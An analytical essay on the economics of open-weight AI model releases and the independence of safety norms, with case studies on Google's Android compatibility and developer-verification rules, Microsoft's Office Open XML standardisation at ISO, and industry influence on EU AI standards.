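# Why companies release open-weight AI models, and what that does to safety norms

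## Why firms give models away and what makes a safety norm independent

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training and uses to turn an input into an answer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through an app or a paid programming interface. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI. Meta, Alibaba, Nvidia and OpenAI have nonetheless all released weights for free.

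Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, from the software-industry analyst firm RedMonk, quotes him and describes open weights as "a tactic, not a business model", meaning that the money has to come from something else the company sells. What else a company sells matters for safety because some of the companies that release weights also help write the rules on what a developer must test, disclose or withhold before a release. Companies that sell closed models also take part in debates over these rules, and they lose customers when a free model is good enough.

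### What a release hands over and what it keeps back

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own machines, keep sensitive data in-house, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. They pay the developer no fee per query, and the developer can't cut them off by closing an account. The download usually doesn't include the training data and code needed to recreate the model. Open source AI is a stricter category that also requires the code and information about the data, though how much information is still in dispute. Most models casually called open source are only open-weight. Meta's Llama models also have a licence that restricts what users may do, which is a second reason they don't qualify as open source.

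Downloads have shifted towards models that don't disclose their training data. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, when open-weight models without that disclosure overtook truly open source ones for the first time. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open AI, checked sixteen notable releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none came with the account of its data that the stricter definition requires.

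Companies also often keep back their best models. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, notes that Google, OpenAI and xAI have released older or lighter models while keeping their leading versions closed. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists what a user must add to the weights to get a working service: accelerator chips, machine-learning staff, and ways to test and monitor the model. Only a small share of AI customers can supply all that. The rest will pay somebody to host the model, so a free model still leaves a good deal to sell.

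A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has saved the files can keep using and sharing them. The host of a closed model can fix it for everyone at once, whereas a corrected open model helps only the users who choose to install it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls open release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The developer also can no longer see who is using the model or for what. Fine-tuning can remove the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, and users can then share the altered copy. A developer of open weights therefore has to settle nearly every safety question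 before release, when the product is ready and the harm is still hypothetical.

### Where the money comes from

The best-known explanation for giving software away concerns complements, which are products that people buy together, such as flights and hotel rooms. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft product manager, applied this to corporate open source in *Strategy Letter V* (2002), a post on his blog, Joel on Software. He argued that a company wants its product's complements to sell at the commodity price, the price set when many competitors sell interchangeable goods, because it can then sell more of its own product and charge more for it. IBM published the interfaces of its personal computer so that other firms would make cheap add-in cards. Microsoft avoided selling IBM an exclusive licence to its operating system so that other manufacturers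 could make cheap PCs that needed it. Netscape gave away a web browser to sell server software. *Laws of Tech* points to an earlier account of the idea in *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian. In AI the free model is the complement, and the revenue comes from chips, cloud hosting or consulting, for which RedMonk's examples are Nvidia, Alibaba and IBM respectively.

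Spolsky's examples are messier than the slogan people took from them. He concedes that the Netscape case is shaky, since the managers may just have gone along with their programmers. He also thinks Sun Microsystems got the strategy wrong. Sun sold hardware, yet it promoted Java, which lets the same program run on any machine, and so helped turn its own product into a commodity. Companies sometimes open things against their own interest, so a release alone doesn't show that there was a clever plan behind it.

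Lerner and Tirole (2000), in *The Simple Economics of Open Source*, argue that releasing proprietary code pays when it raises a company's profit on a complementary product by more than the profit it gives up by no longer selling the code. The profit given up is smallest for a company that is too small to compete in the market for the code, or so far behind the leader that it is about to drop out. By the same logic, a company that catches up should become less willing to release its code. There is some evidence of this in AI. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, cite work by Habibi showing that the incentive to release may weaken as a model approaches the technological frontier. Lerner and Tirole also expected companies to underspend on open projects, because each one shares the benefit with every other seller of the same complement, and they proposed a consortium as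 the remedy.

A free product can also hurt a competitor who charges for one. Sun stood to gain from anything that weakened Microsoft, and Oracle had reason to adapt its database to Linux, the free operating system, to depend less on Sun's operating system. In such cases, the company is protecting its existing revenue from a supplier or rival with too much power over it. But the damage to the rival has limits. Microsoft was openly hostile to Linux but later supported it on its own cloud, and Oracle bought the developer of MySQL, a popular free alternative to its main product.

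Free models are valuable to a company partly because developers who have learned to build on its model tend to produce tools that fit its systems. Mark Zuckerberg, whom Foster quotes, has said that open source software "often becomes an industry standard", after which Meta can more easily integrate new innovations into its products. Google's TensorFlow, a free toolkit for building AI, ran smoothly on the specialised chips that Google rents out through its cloud, so it brought in hosting customers. A light or outdated free model can likewise serve as a sample that draws users towards the paid platform. Foster calls all these approaches "strategic market openness". The definition is openness in valuable components that fits a firm's "capitalist or non-capitalist goals", and it is hard to think of a release that this would exclude.

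Jamison and Yu tried to measure how much of the payoff from openness lies in the future. Using Hugging Face data and model documentation, they estimated an economic model in which owners choose how open to be and outside developers then choose what to build on. The immediate benefits of openness were less than half of its immediate costs. They infer that the rest is the expected value of learning from what outsiders do with the AI model and building a better successor. That inference depends heavily on the assumption that owners choose well. The method sets the costs of openness to match the choices companies made and attributes whatever short-run benefits can't explain to expected long-run benefits, so it would treat a blunder like Sun's as evidence of those benefits.

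Recruiting is a smaller motive. Programmers like work that outsiders can see because it advertises their ability, so a company that lets them publish can more easily attract good ones and keep them working hard. This gives the company better staff for the products it charges for. The drawback, Lerner and Tirole add, is that competitors can see the programmers' ability too.

Reputation brings in money when goodwill towards the free product carries over to a paid one. Lerner and Tirole doubted that public relations could sustain an open source strategy, since programmers and consumers "presumably cannot be so easily fooled over an extended period". Critics of AI companies are less confident of this, and use the term "open washing" for claiming credit for being open source while withholding the data and documentation. Download figures partly support the critics, since developers have moved towards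 models that disclose less and have not obviously punished any company for it.

Law and public money can also encourage firms to release weights. The EU's AI Act exempts models that count as open source from some of its duties, which saves their developers the cost of complying with them. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats the regulator's choice of definition as an economic incentive. A company whose model is close to meeting or missing the definition has good reason to care how it is drawn. Governments can also subsidise developers more directly. RedMonk describes China's $8 billion National AI Industry Investment Fund as one of the ways the state subsidises Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, all of which release weights.

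### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic gives a sense of how strong the complement motive can be, and of what it does to safety. Suppose that one company sells computing power, that each customer needs one unit of compute and one model, and that demand is 100 minus the combined price. Compute costs the seller 20 a unit. Write m for the price of the model and p for the price of compute. The compute seller's profit is

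(p − 20) × (100 − m − p)

and it is largest when p = (120 − m) / 2.

| Situation | Model price | Best compute price | Units sold | Compute profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival sells the model | 40 | 40 | 20 | 400 |
| The model is free | 0 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Free model, with a safeguard that cuts demand by 10 | 0 | 55 | 35 | 1,225 |
| Free model, with a safeguard that raises demand by 10 | 0 | 65 | 45 | 2,025 |

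A free model quadruples the compute seller's profit, so the company would pay up to 1,200 to have one created, even though it would earn nothing from the model itself. Customers also benefit, because the combined price drops from 80 to 60, and twice as many of them buy.

The third row adds a safeguard that makes the product less attractive, which lowers demand by 10 at every price and profit by 375. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is a realistic example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates it ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training, but it may remove some of the model's useful abilities. A seller who cares only about profit will adopt the safeguard voluntarily only if it expects to save more than 375 in liability or lost trust. With open weights that saving may well be small, because if the developer cannot trace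 a misuse, a victim will also struggle to show that the developer is responsible. Harm to other people affects the seller's decision only through liability or lost trust, so the seller would leave out a safeguard that spared strangers 5,000 in damage if it expected to save less than 375 itself.

Sometimes buyers want the safeguard. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 26% named security, privacy or compliance concerns as a challenge in using open models, and closed vendors already include compliance with security and medical-privacy standards in what they sell. In the fourth row, the safeguard raises demand by 10. The seller gains 425 and will adopt the safeguard if it costs less than that to build, so nobody has to enforce the norm. But buyers mostly pay to protect themselves. A hospital will pay to keep its records private, though it has much less reason to pay to prevent a stranger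 from using the same model to design a pathogen.

Companies that sell closed models have a financial reason to oppose free ones. Suppose that many firms sell compute at its cost of 20, and that a single company sells the model, which costs nothing to copy. That company will charge 40 for it, sell 40 units and earn 1,600. A free model of equal quality would eliminate that profit, so a safety rule that kept free models off the market would be worth up to 1,600 to the company even if it made nobody safer. This is a reason to look closely at such companies' warnings about open weights, but hardly a reason to dismiss them. RedMonk's analysts take roughly this view of Anthropic, which sells closed models. They see a clear commercial incentive in its warnings and also, by all accounts, deep conviction.

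### Five questions about a safety norm

A safety norm is a shared expectation, written or not, about what a developer must test, disclose, restrict or withhold when it releases a model. It can be a statute, a licence clause, a habit that most developers observe, or a safety framework, which is a document in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Many norms have a sponsor, a company that pays for a model, project, foundation or standards effort and gains commercially from its success. A rule-making body is captured when it serves the parties it should constrain or arbitrate between. This can happen without bribery, because a company lends the body staff or wrote the first draft of its rules. Motives are hard to observe from outside, but the arrangements around a norm are mostly on the record, and five questions cover them.

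A safety norm's independence depends partly on who pays for the work behind it. Z.AI releases open-weight models and co-wrote the guidelines of Tse and colleagues, and three of the eight contributors work there. Academic research can have interested funders too. Lerner and Tirole disclose on their first page that Tirole's institute in Toulouse received research grants from Microsoft, the company most threatened by the software they were studying. Such disclosure lets readers take the funder's interest into account, though the interest remains.

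A norm's independence depends partly on who can change it. At Apache, the volunteer project behind a widely used web server, a significant change needed at least three votes in favour and no vetoes from a governing group whose members had mostly earned their places by contributing. Netscape, by contrast, at first insisted on terms that would have let it relicense its open-source project's code as a proprietary product. Lerner and Tirole suspect that a corporation may be unable to make a believable promise to stay open. AT&T, for example, licensed its Unix operating system to universities for as little as $150 (Kelkar, 2026, *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot*), but began to enforce its property rights in the early 1980s. AI companies have also changed their release terms from one version to the next, some towards openness and some away from it. People still have the weights they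 have already downloaded, but a company can release its next model under a different licence.

Open weights let outside researchers examine the model itself, so they can test a developer's claims far more thoroughly than they could through a paid interface. But they get the weights on the day of release, too late for a bad result to prevent it. Researchers checking a safety norm need earlier access if their findings are to affect the decision to release, and unless the law requires otherwise, the developer chooses who gets it.

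Foster points out that the owner of a licensed model has to take action against a violation after it has happened, which makes licences rather weak as contracts. If the model runs on a stranger's computer, the owner may never learn of the violation. A developer that breaks its own safety framework may also face no consequence worse than a week of bad press.

The last question is whether the norm has ever stopped something a sponsor wanted. In 2019 OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, citing risks including spam and offensive output, and released them nine months later. OpenAI had imposed this delay on itself and could lift it at any time. Delays are poor evidence in any case, since RedMonk attributes the early ones largely to safety reviews but thinks commercial reasons are now much more likely. Better evidence would be a release that the company wanted, could have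 made money from, and gave up because the norm forbade it. A norm with no such case on record may still have worked, if developers have learned not to propose what it rules out, but outsiders would find it very hard to distinguish from a norm with no effect.

A norm can do badly on all five questions and still be right. IBM published its interfaces to sell computers, and buyers still got cheap memory cards. Tse and colleagues leave loss of human control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, saying there is no substantial evidence that it does. This is convenient for a company that releases open weights, but it may also be true. They also argue that open models need more cautious danger thresholds than closed ones because nobody can step in after release, a position that is inconvenient for Z.AI. Each claim needs to be judged on its evidence, whoever paid for the document.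 An independent body can also demand a useless test. The sponsor's interest does affect how long a good norm will last. The compute seller in the example keeps the safeguard for as long as customers want it. If they stop caring, only someone with their own funding and some power to penalise the seller can keep it in place.

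## Android and Google's compatibility rules

Android runs on most of the world's smartphones. Google pays for its development and publishes the source code for anyone to use and change. But Google also decides which versions count as compatible, and in 2026 it began to decide which developers' apps install normally. It defends these rules as protection for users. European competition authorities spent more than a decade examining some of them, which has left an unusually full record of how a company can keep control of software it gives away.

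### Why Google gave away an operating system

Google earns most of its money from search advertising. In the mid-2000s people began to use the internet on phones as well as desktop PCs, and whoever supplied a phone's software could choose its search engine. The European Commission says in *Antitrust* (2018), a summary of its decision against Google, that the company anticipated this shift and bought Android's original developer in 2005 to make sure people kept using Google Search on mobile devices. A free operating system complements search because it makes phones cheaper to produce, and more phones mean more searches. Owning Android also made Google less dependent on rivals. If a rival had supplied the software on most phones, Google would have had to pay for its place on them or risk losing it.

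An open licence puts that insurance in doubt, since a phone maker can take the code, remove Google Search and install a competitor. Programmers call a modified version that is developed separately a fork. Amazon built one called Fire OS. To protect search, Google had to make forks unattractive to phone makers while keeping the code open.

### How control survived an open licence

Android's published code covers the basic functions of a phone. It doesn't include the Play Store, Google Search or Google's other apps, and a manufacturer that wants those has to sign a contract. Few manufacturers could do without them, because buyers expected a new phone to come with the Play Store and couldn't lawfully download it themselves. By 2018 the Play Store accounted for more than 90% of apps downloaded on Android devices. Google's other controls are effective mainly because manufacturers depend on these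 apps.

A device has to pass a compatibility test before it can carry Google's apps. For each version of Android, Google publishes a list of requirements and a set of automated tests, which manufacturers run on their own devices. Many of the requirements are meant to ensure that an app written for one phone will work on another. Others concern security, such as preventing one app from reading another's data. Google also owns the Android trademark and allows it only on compatible devices, so Amazon can use the code in its tablets but can't sell them as Android tablets. The trademark alone is a fairly weak control, since buyers care more about apps than about the name.

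The anti-fragmentation agreements restricted manufacturers much more than the compatibility test did. *General Court Partially Annuls European Commission Decision in Google Android*, an account by Google's lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb, explains that manufacturers who wanted Google's apps agreed not to sell devices running incompatible forks. Google later renamed this contract the Android Compatibility Commitment. A compatibility test shows buyers that apps will run on a particular phone, but the agreement covered everything the manufacturer sold. A company with twenty Google phones therefore couldn't try a single fork phone without risking the loss of Google's apps on the other twenty. The Commission found evidence that this had kept a number of large manufacturers from developing and selling Fire OS devices.

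Google also bundled its apps. A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store had to install Google Search and, from 2012, the Chrome browser. People tend to keep using the apps that come with their phone. In 2016, more than 95% of searches on Android devices went through Google, against less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of preinstallation, because people who chose a Windows phone may already have liked Microsoft's products more, but the gap is very large.

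Google also gave some big manufacturers and network operators a share of its advertising revenue, on condition that they installed no rival search service on any device in an agreed range. Suppose a manufacturer sells 10 million phones and Google pays it €2 for each. If a rival wants a place on just 1 million of them, accepting would cost the manufacturer the whole €20 million, so the rival would have to offer €20 for each of its phones to make up the loss.

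Over time Google put more of what apps depend on outside the open code. Google Play Services, a proprietary package introduced in 2012, gives apps functions such as location, notifications and sign-in. An app that relies on it won't work properly on a fork unless somebody builds a substitute. There was a good safety reason for this design, because manufacturers were slow to pass on operating system updates and Google could now fix faults in the package on old phones without waiting for them. But it also left anyone starting a fork with more to build.

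In March 2025 Google moved all Android development to private branches, working copies of the code that only Google and its partners can see. It had previously developed some components in public, but said that keeping the public and private copies in step had become a burden. Google still publishes the code under the same licence when it releases a new version, but outsiders can no longer follow changes and object to them before release.

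### What the European authorities decided

In July 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for abusing its dominant position through the bundling, the exclusivity payments and the ban on forks. It found that the earliest of these abuses began in 2011 and that all were part of one strategy to protect Google's position in search. The Commission objected only to the contracts around Android, not to the open source model. Google said that Android had "created more choice for everyone, not less" (Fortune, 2018), and appealed.

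Google argued that it needed the ban on forks to prevent fragmentation, in which many versions of Android diverge and apps stop working across them. The Commission replied that Google could have set technical requirements for devices carrying its own apps without forbidding manufacturers to sell other devices. It also said Google had produced no credible evidence that forks would suffer technical failures or be unable to support apps.

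The Commission's point about technical requirements is hard to rebut, because the ban still lacks a justification even though common tests are useful. Its complaint about missing evidence is weaker, because Google's contracts had discouraged large manufacturers from building forks, so there were few on which to test the claim. Some apps would certainly have broken on a fork without Play Services, though partly because of Google's own design.

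The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, largely agreed with the Commission in 2022 but reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court largely confirms the Commission’s decision* (2022), the General Court annulled the finding that the exclusivity payments across a range of devices were abusive in themselves. The Commission had not supported its claim that the payments covered a significant part of the search market, had made mistakes in calculating whether an equally efficient rival could match them, and had refused Google a hearing on that calculation. The arithmetic above therefore shows how such payments could shut out a rival, but the Commission did not prove that Google's payments had this effect.

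Google did worse on its ban on forks. The judges accepted that forks could have competed with Google, and that the ban had strengthened its position in search and limited users' choices. They also held that Android's open source licence did not constrain Google's dominance enough. Anyone may copy the code, but that puts little pressure on Google if manufacturers can't afford to sell devices that run the copies.

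Google lost its final appeal on 2 July 2026, when the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld both the fine and the rejection of Google's justifications for the anti-fragmentation agreements (press release *Google Android*, 2026). Google had already changed its European terms after the 2018 decision, when it began charging manufacturers for its apps and let them sell forks alongside Google phones. But the contracts had been unlawful since 2011, and Android already ran on about 80% of smart mobile devices by the time the Commission acted.

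### Identity checks for developers

In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity and register their apps before anyone could install them on a certified Android device, meaning one that Google has approved to carry its apps. The rule would also cover sideloading, which is installing an app from outside an official store. Frey (2025), a Google vice-president, justified the rule in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* by saying that criminals build convincing copies of real apps to steal financial data, and return under another name when Google takes one down. Frey compared the rule to an airport identity check, which is separate from the bag search. Brazil's banking federation and the governments of Indonesia and Thailand welcomed the plan.

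Frey reported that Google had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on its own store. By March 2026, the figure in Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) was over 90 times. Neither post explains how Google calculated its figure, or whether it counted apps or installations. Sideloading is probably riskier, and some opponents of the rule agree. The European Pirate Party (2026), which called for regulators to intervene, accepts that sideloaded malware "causes real harm to users".

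The figures don't measure how much malware identity checks would prevent. A criminal can use a stolen identity or pay somebody else to register. Google has required verification on its own store since 2023, so it could have published the amount of malware there before and after the change. Frey wrote only that the company had seen "firsthand how helpful" identification was.

The strongest opposition came from F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for free and open source apps. As heise online's *F-Droid* explains, its users can be confident that each app comes from the published source code and that nobody has tampered with it, so the developer's real identity doesn't matter. Google's rule ties each app's unique identifier to a registered developer, and Google checks the developer's name but doesn't review the code. F-Droid said it couldn't take over identifiers on behalf of other people or force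 volunteers to register with Google. It warned in September 2025 that the rule would "end the F-Droid project" as people knew it.

Keep Android Open's open letter *Mandatory Developer Registration for Android App Distribution* (February 2026) raised broader objections. Its 54 signatories, including F-Droid, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Tor Project, which makes software for anonymous browsing, argued that a central register would let Google disable any app on any certified device, including apps from developers who had deliberately avoided its store. They said it would also expose developers who work on politically sensitive tools and exclude those in countries where sanctions prevent Google from registering them. They pointed out that Android already isolates apps from one another and scans them for malware, and that Google hadn't shown these protections to be inadequate.

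Some of the signatories have commercial reasons to resist Google. Brave and Vivaldi make browsers that compete with Chrome, and Proton sells an alternative to Gmail. Their complaint about evidence is still fair, because a high rate of malware outside the Play Store doesn't show that registration is the remedy.

Google made some concessions. Students and hobbyists can get a free account without showing government identification. These accounts at first allowed them to share apps with up to 20 devices, and later with 50. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps through a process Google calls the advanced flow. The user turns on a developer setting, authenticates, restarts the phone and waits 24 hours, and can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Anyone who installs apps from a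 computer with ADB, a tool for programmers, can skip the wait.

The day-long delay makes sense as a defence against fraud, because a scammer hurrying a victim through an installation over the phone will struggle to keep up the pressure for that long. But the delay also puts off people who just want an app from F-Droid. In a poll of Android Authority's readers, 82% called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open, though readers of a site for Android enthusiasts are not typical phone owners.

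Google's developer verification rule took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. Google had planned to apply it to every app installed on a certified device in those countries, but a day before the start it added a note to its March post saying that the first stage would apply only to participating stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the worldwide rollout begins in January 2027 with seven app distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and will extend over several months to sideloaded apps and open source stores.

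F-Droid therefore hasn't yet faced the rule it said would end it. *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown* (Mehta, 2026) reports that F-Droid was still operating in September 2026 and was about to release its biggest update in ten years. Google says that registered apps now make up over 99% of Android installations. This figure is less reassuring for F-Droid than it sounds, because Google registered eligible Play Store apps automatically, and a count of installations gives very little weight to thousands of small apps with few users each.

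The staggered start is unlikely to help settle whether verification works. Google can compare fraud in the four countries with fraud elsewhere, but only for three months before the worldwide rollout begins, and the first stage left out most of the sideloading that Google considers dangerous.

### The five questions

| Question | Compatibility test | Developer verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Google writes the tests; manufacturers pay to make devices comply | Google runs the system; most developers outside its store pay a fee |
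| Who can change it? | Google | Google |
| Who checks it? | Manufacturers run the tests and Google approves devices | Google checks identities and supplies the malware figures |
| What does a breach cost? | The manufacturer loses Google's apps | The developer loses normal installation on certified devices |
| Has it ever stopped something Google wanted? | No known case | No known case |

Both norms carry penalties, which most voluntary promises about AI safety lack. Few people will buy a manufacturer's phone if it doesn't have the Play Store. But the penalties apply only to companies other than Google, and neither norm gives anyone a way to stop Google from shipping a feature or distributing its own app. The Commission, which did stop Google, has public funding and powers that Google can't revoke.

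The compatibility test is arguably still worth keeping, because it lets developers write one app for phones from many manufacturers and gives buyers a minimum level of security that a cheap brand might otherwise skip. The Commission never disputed Google's right to impose the test on devices carrying its apps. The ban on selling anything else broke the law, and Google could drop that ban while keeping the test.

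The useful part of developer verification may be hard to separate from Google's control over it. Keep Android Open says that the advanced flow runs through Google Play Services, so Google could tighten or remove it without updating the operating system. One possible remedy is to let other organisations verify developers. Google already allows something similar among the large stores. TechRepublic's *Google Confirms Timeline for Android Developer Verification* reports that participating stores will recognise each other's verification of developers. If Samsung can verify a developer, Google would need to explain why an independent registrar couldn't.

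Google can add a safety rule to phones that people already own because those phones still depend on its services. An open-weight model doesn't depend on its developer once it has been downloaded, but the developer could copy Google's method by supplying cloud hosting, support or another valuable service only to users who leave the safeguards in place. Users who removed the safeguards would lose access to that service, but the developer could also withhold it to punish customers who turned to a competitor.

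## Microsoft's Office format at ISO

Google writes Android's compatibility rules itself. A company can also ask a standards body to adopt its specification, and buyers may trust that body more than the company. Microsoft did this with Office Open XML, the format of .docx files, which became an international standard in 2008 after an unusually bitter vote at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and Britain's BSI. Microsoft and other technology companies now help write Europe's AI standards through a similar system of committees and national votes.

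### What was at stake

People bought Office partly because everybody else's documents were in its formats. The older formats were proprietary, so rivals had to work out their structure from the files. This advantage came under threat in November 2006, when ISO published OpenDocument, a competing format that Sun Microsystems and IBM supported. A government could now require an ISO standard for public documents, and Office's format wasn't one. Directions on Microsoft (2007), an analyst firm that follows the company, linked the vote on Microsoft's format to efforts to limit governments' use of proprietary formats.

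Microsoft's opponents had money at stake too. IBM led a worldwide campaign urging national bodies not even to consider the new format. A Microsoft director complained that IBM and the Free Software Foundation, a campaign group, were lobbying governments to mandate OpenDocument because they "couldn't compete technically".

### The fast track and the failed ballot

Microsoft first took 2,000 pages of documentation to Ecma International, an industry consortium. Two Microsoft employees chaired the Ecma committee, whose terms required a standard "fully compatible" with the format Microsoft had submitted. The text grew to about 6,000 pages. Ecma approved it in December 2006, and IBM was the only one of 21 members to vote against it.

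Ecma then submitted it to ISO's fast track, which lets a recognised outside body propose a finished standard without the usual drafting stages. National bodies first point out conflicts with existing standards, then vote over five months and attach comments. They then meet to work through the comments, after which each body has 30 days to change its vote. To be approved, the standard needs at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members (countries obliged to vote in the relevant committee), and no more than a quarter of all national votes can be against it. Abstentions don't count.

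| | Needed | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participating members in favour | at least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| All national votes against | at most 25% | 26% | 14% |

In the first ballot, 51 countries approved the format, 18 rejected it and 18 abstained. Participating members voted 17 to 15 in favor, so Microsoft needed five of the 15 opponents to change sides.

The number of participating members had risen sharply, to 41 according to the ISO announcement that Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500* reproduces. Leenaars (2007), in *ooXML*, a message to fellow members of the Internet Society, counted 30 original members, of whom 14 seemed to have voted against. If that is right, only one of the 11 newcomers voted against. The pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that Microsoft recruited the newcomers, and their votes didn't win Microsoft the ballot.

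Better evidence comes from some of the national committees that decided each country's vote. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee asked two partner companies to join the committee and vote yes in return for "marketing contributions". Microsoft itself reported this to Sweden's standards institute, saying that the employee had broken company policy and that it had retracted the request. The committee voted 80% in favour, but the institute annulled the result because one company had voted more than once. In Norway, the committee grew from six or seven members to 30. All the original members opposed the format, and Norway voted against it in 2007.

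### The Geneva meeting and the appeals

The national bodies had sent in 1,027 distinct comments. Ecma replied with 1,600 pages of responses, which the bodies had six weeks to read before meeting in Geneva in February 2008. In five days, the delegates discussed about a fifth of the 873 proposed changes, roughly 35 a day. They decided the rest without debate by marking each one approve, disapprove or abstain on a form.

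Enough countries then changed their votes that the format passed both tests (ISO, 2008). Norway's standards body was among those that switched to yes, although most of its committee still wanted no, and 13 of the committee's 23 members later resigned. So the new members hadn't given Microsoft a majority on the committee, and the administrators made the decision.

The national bodies of South Africa, Brazil, India and Venezuela appealed. The heads of ISO and IEC, the electrical standards organisation that shares the committee, advised that the process had followed the rules and the appeals should not proceed. The appeals did not win enough support on the two organisations' management boards, and ISO published the standard in November 2008. Britain's High Court also turned down a challenge to BSI's yes vote, finding no arguable breach of procedure. DIN, which had voted for the format, saw no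 serious breach either but concluded that the fast-track rules needed to change. That seems the fairest conclusion, since the rules had let delegates approve hundreds of changes they had never discussed.

### How a company can steer a standard

Packing a committee is the easiest way to influence a standard where few people take part, as in Norway, and also the easiest to restrict. Sweden's institute now requires members to take part in the work before they can vote. That rule doesn't limit the influence a company gains by supplying the draft. Ecma's terms let other members correct Microsoft's design but not choose a different one, and would have restricted even a balanced committee in the same way.

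A company can also outlast volunteers. Microsoft could pay people to work full time on 6,000 pages, while many of its critics had other jobs. This can happen without bad intent, because a long and complicated text is easier to review with paid staff.

Control of the reference implementation, the program that other programs have to match, is the hardest advantage to remove. Rival programs must open the files that Office actually produces, whatever the standard requires. One reader of a Microsoft employee's post about the approval asked, "So when will MS Office implement the standard?" (Microsoft, 2008). Ecma had proposed to keep maintaining the standard's text, but a joint ISO and IEC group took over that work, while Microsoft still decided what Office would do.

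Microsoft has a reasonable defence. The process produced thousands of pages of free documentation for a format that most offices used, and critics obtained hundreds of amendments. The British Library and the US Library of Congress, which need to open documents long after the software that made them has gone, worked on the Ecma committee and supported the result. Even Patrick Durusau, the editor of the OpenDocument standard, called it a "poster child" for open standards development. Microsoft could have published the documentation without ISO, but governments' demand for a recognised standard gave it a strong reason to finish, and approval removed much of that pressure.

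### Who writes Europe's AI standards

CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies made up of national standards organisations, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The committee writes standards that support the EU AI Act. If the European Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The standards mainly concern AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, so they don't directly determine whether a company may release a model's weights.

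CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one in *Bias baked in* (2025), mostly from LinkedIn. It found 143 people, of whom 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the members, and Amazon had two. More than half of the corporate members came from European companies, most of which had only one member.

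The count is incomplete and relies on what people post about themselves. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the membership at more than 200 but agreed that industry was the majority, which it called a "functional feature" of technical standards. A year later, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half, based on a questionnaire whose results are kept on an internal platform. The two counts may differ partly because a consultant can appear as industry in one and as independent in the other, and consultants don't have to declare publicly who pays them. The Commission can't easily resolve the difference, because the membership list gives each expert's national standards body but not their employer.

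Counting committee members is a poor way to judge influence. One official on a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

### Whether the same methods work on AI standards

A multinational can join the national body of any country where it has an office. An anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft staff regularly lead at least three national delegations, though delegation leaders have to present the position their national body agreed. Consumer groups, unions, environmentalists and small businesses are each represented at JTC 21 by an EU-funded organisation, but none of the four organisations can vote. They can join the drafting groups and, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026), can attach an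 opinion that all voters see during the ballot, a right that other experts lack.

The dispute over supplying the draft concerned ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. A Microsoft employee who had edited it also became the editor of JTC 21's work on the subject. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large technology companies pushed hard for Europe to adopt it. The standard deals with risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act deals with risk to people's health, safety and rights. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line to decide what to keep. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that a small-business organisation led the working group responsible and that the consumer body ANEC had experts involved from the beginning.

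Outlasting volunteers is probably the most effective method at JTC 21. The union confederation ETUC receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, including AI. One non-profit expert needed nine months to get access to the documents. The rush to finish has also cut back the formal process. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary measure that lets a draft skip the final vote if it does well in public consultation. The committee then deals with any comments in the next version. ISO's fast track at least gave national bodies a second vote after the Geneva meeting.

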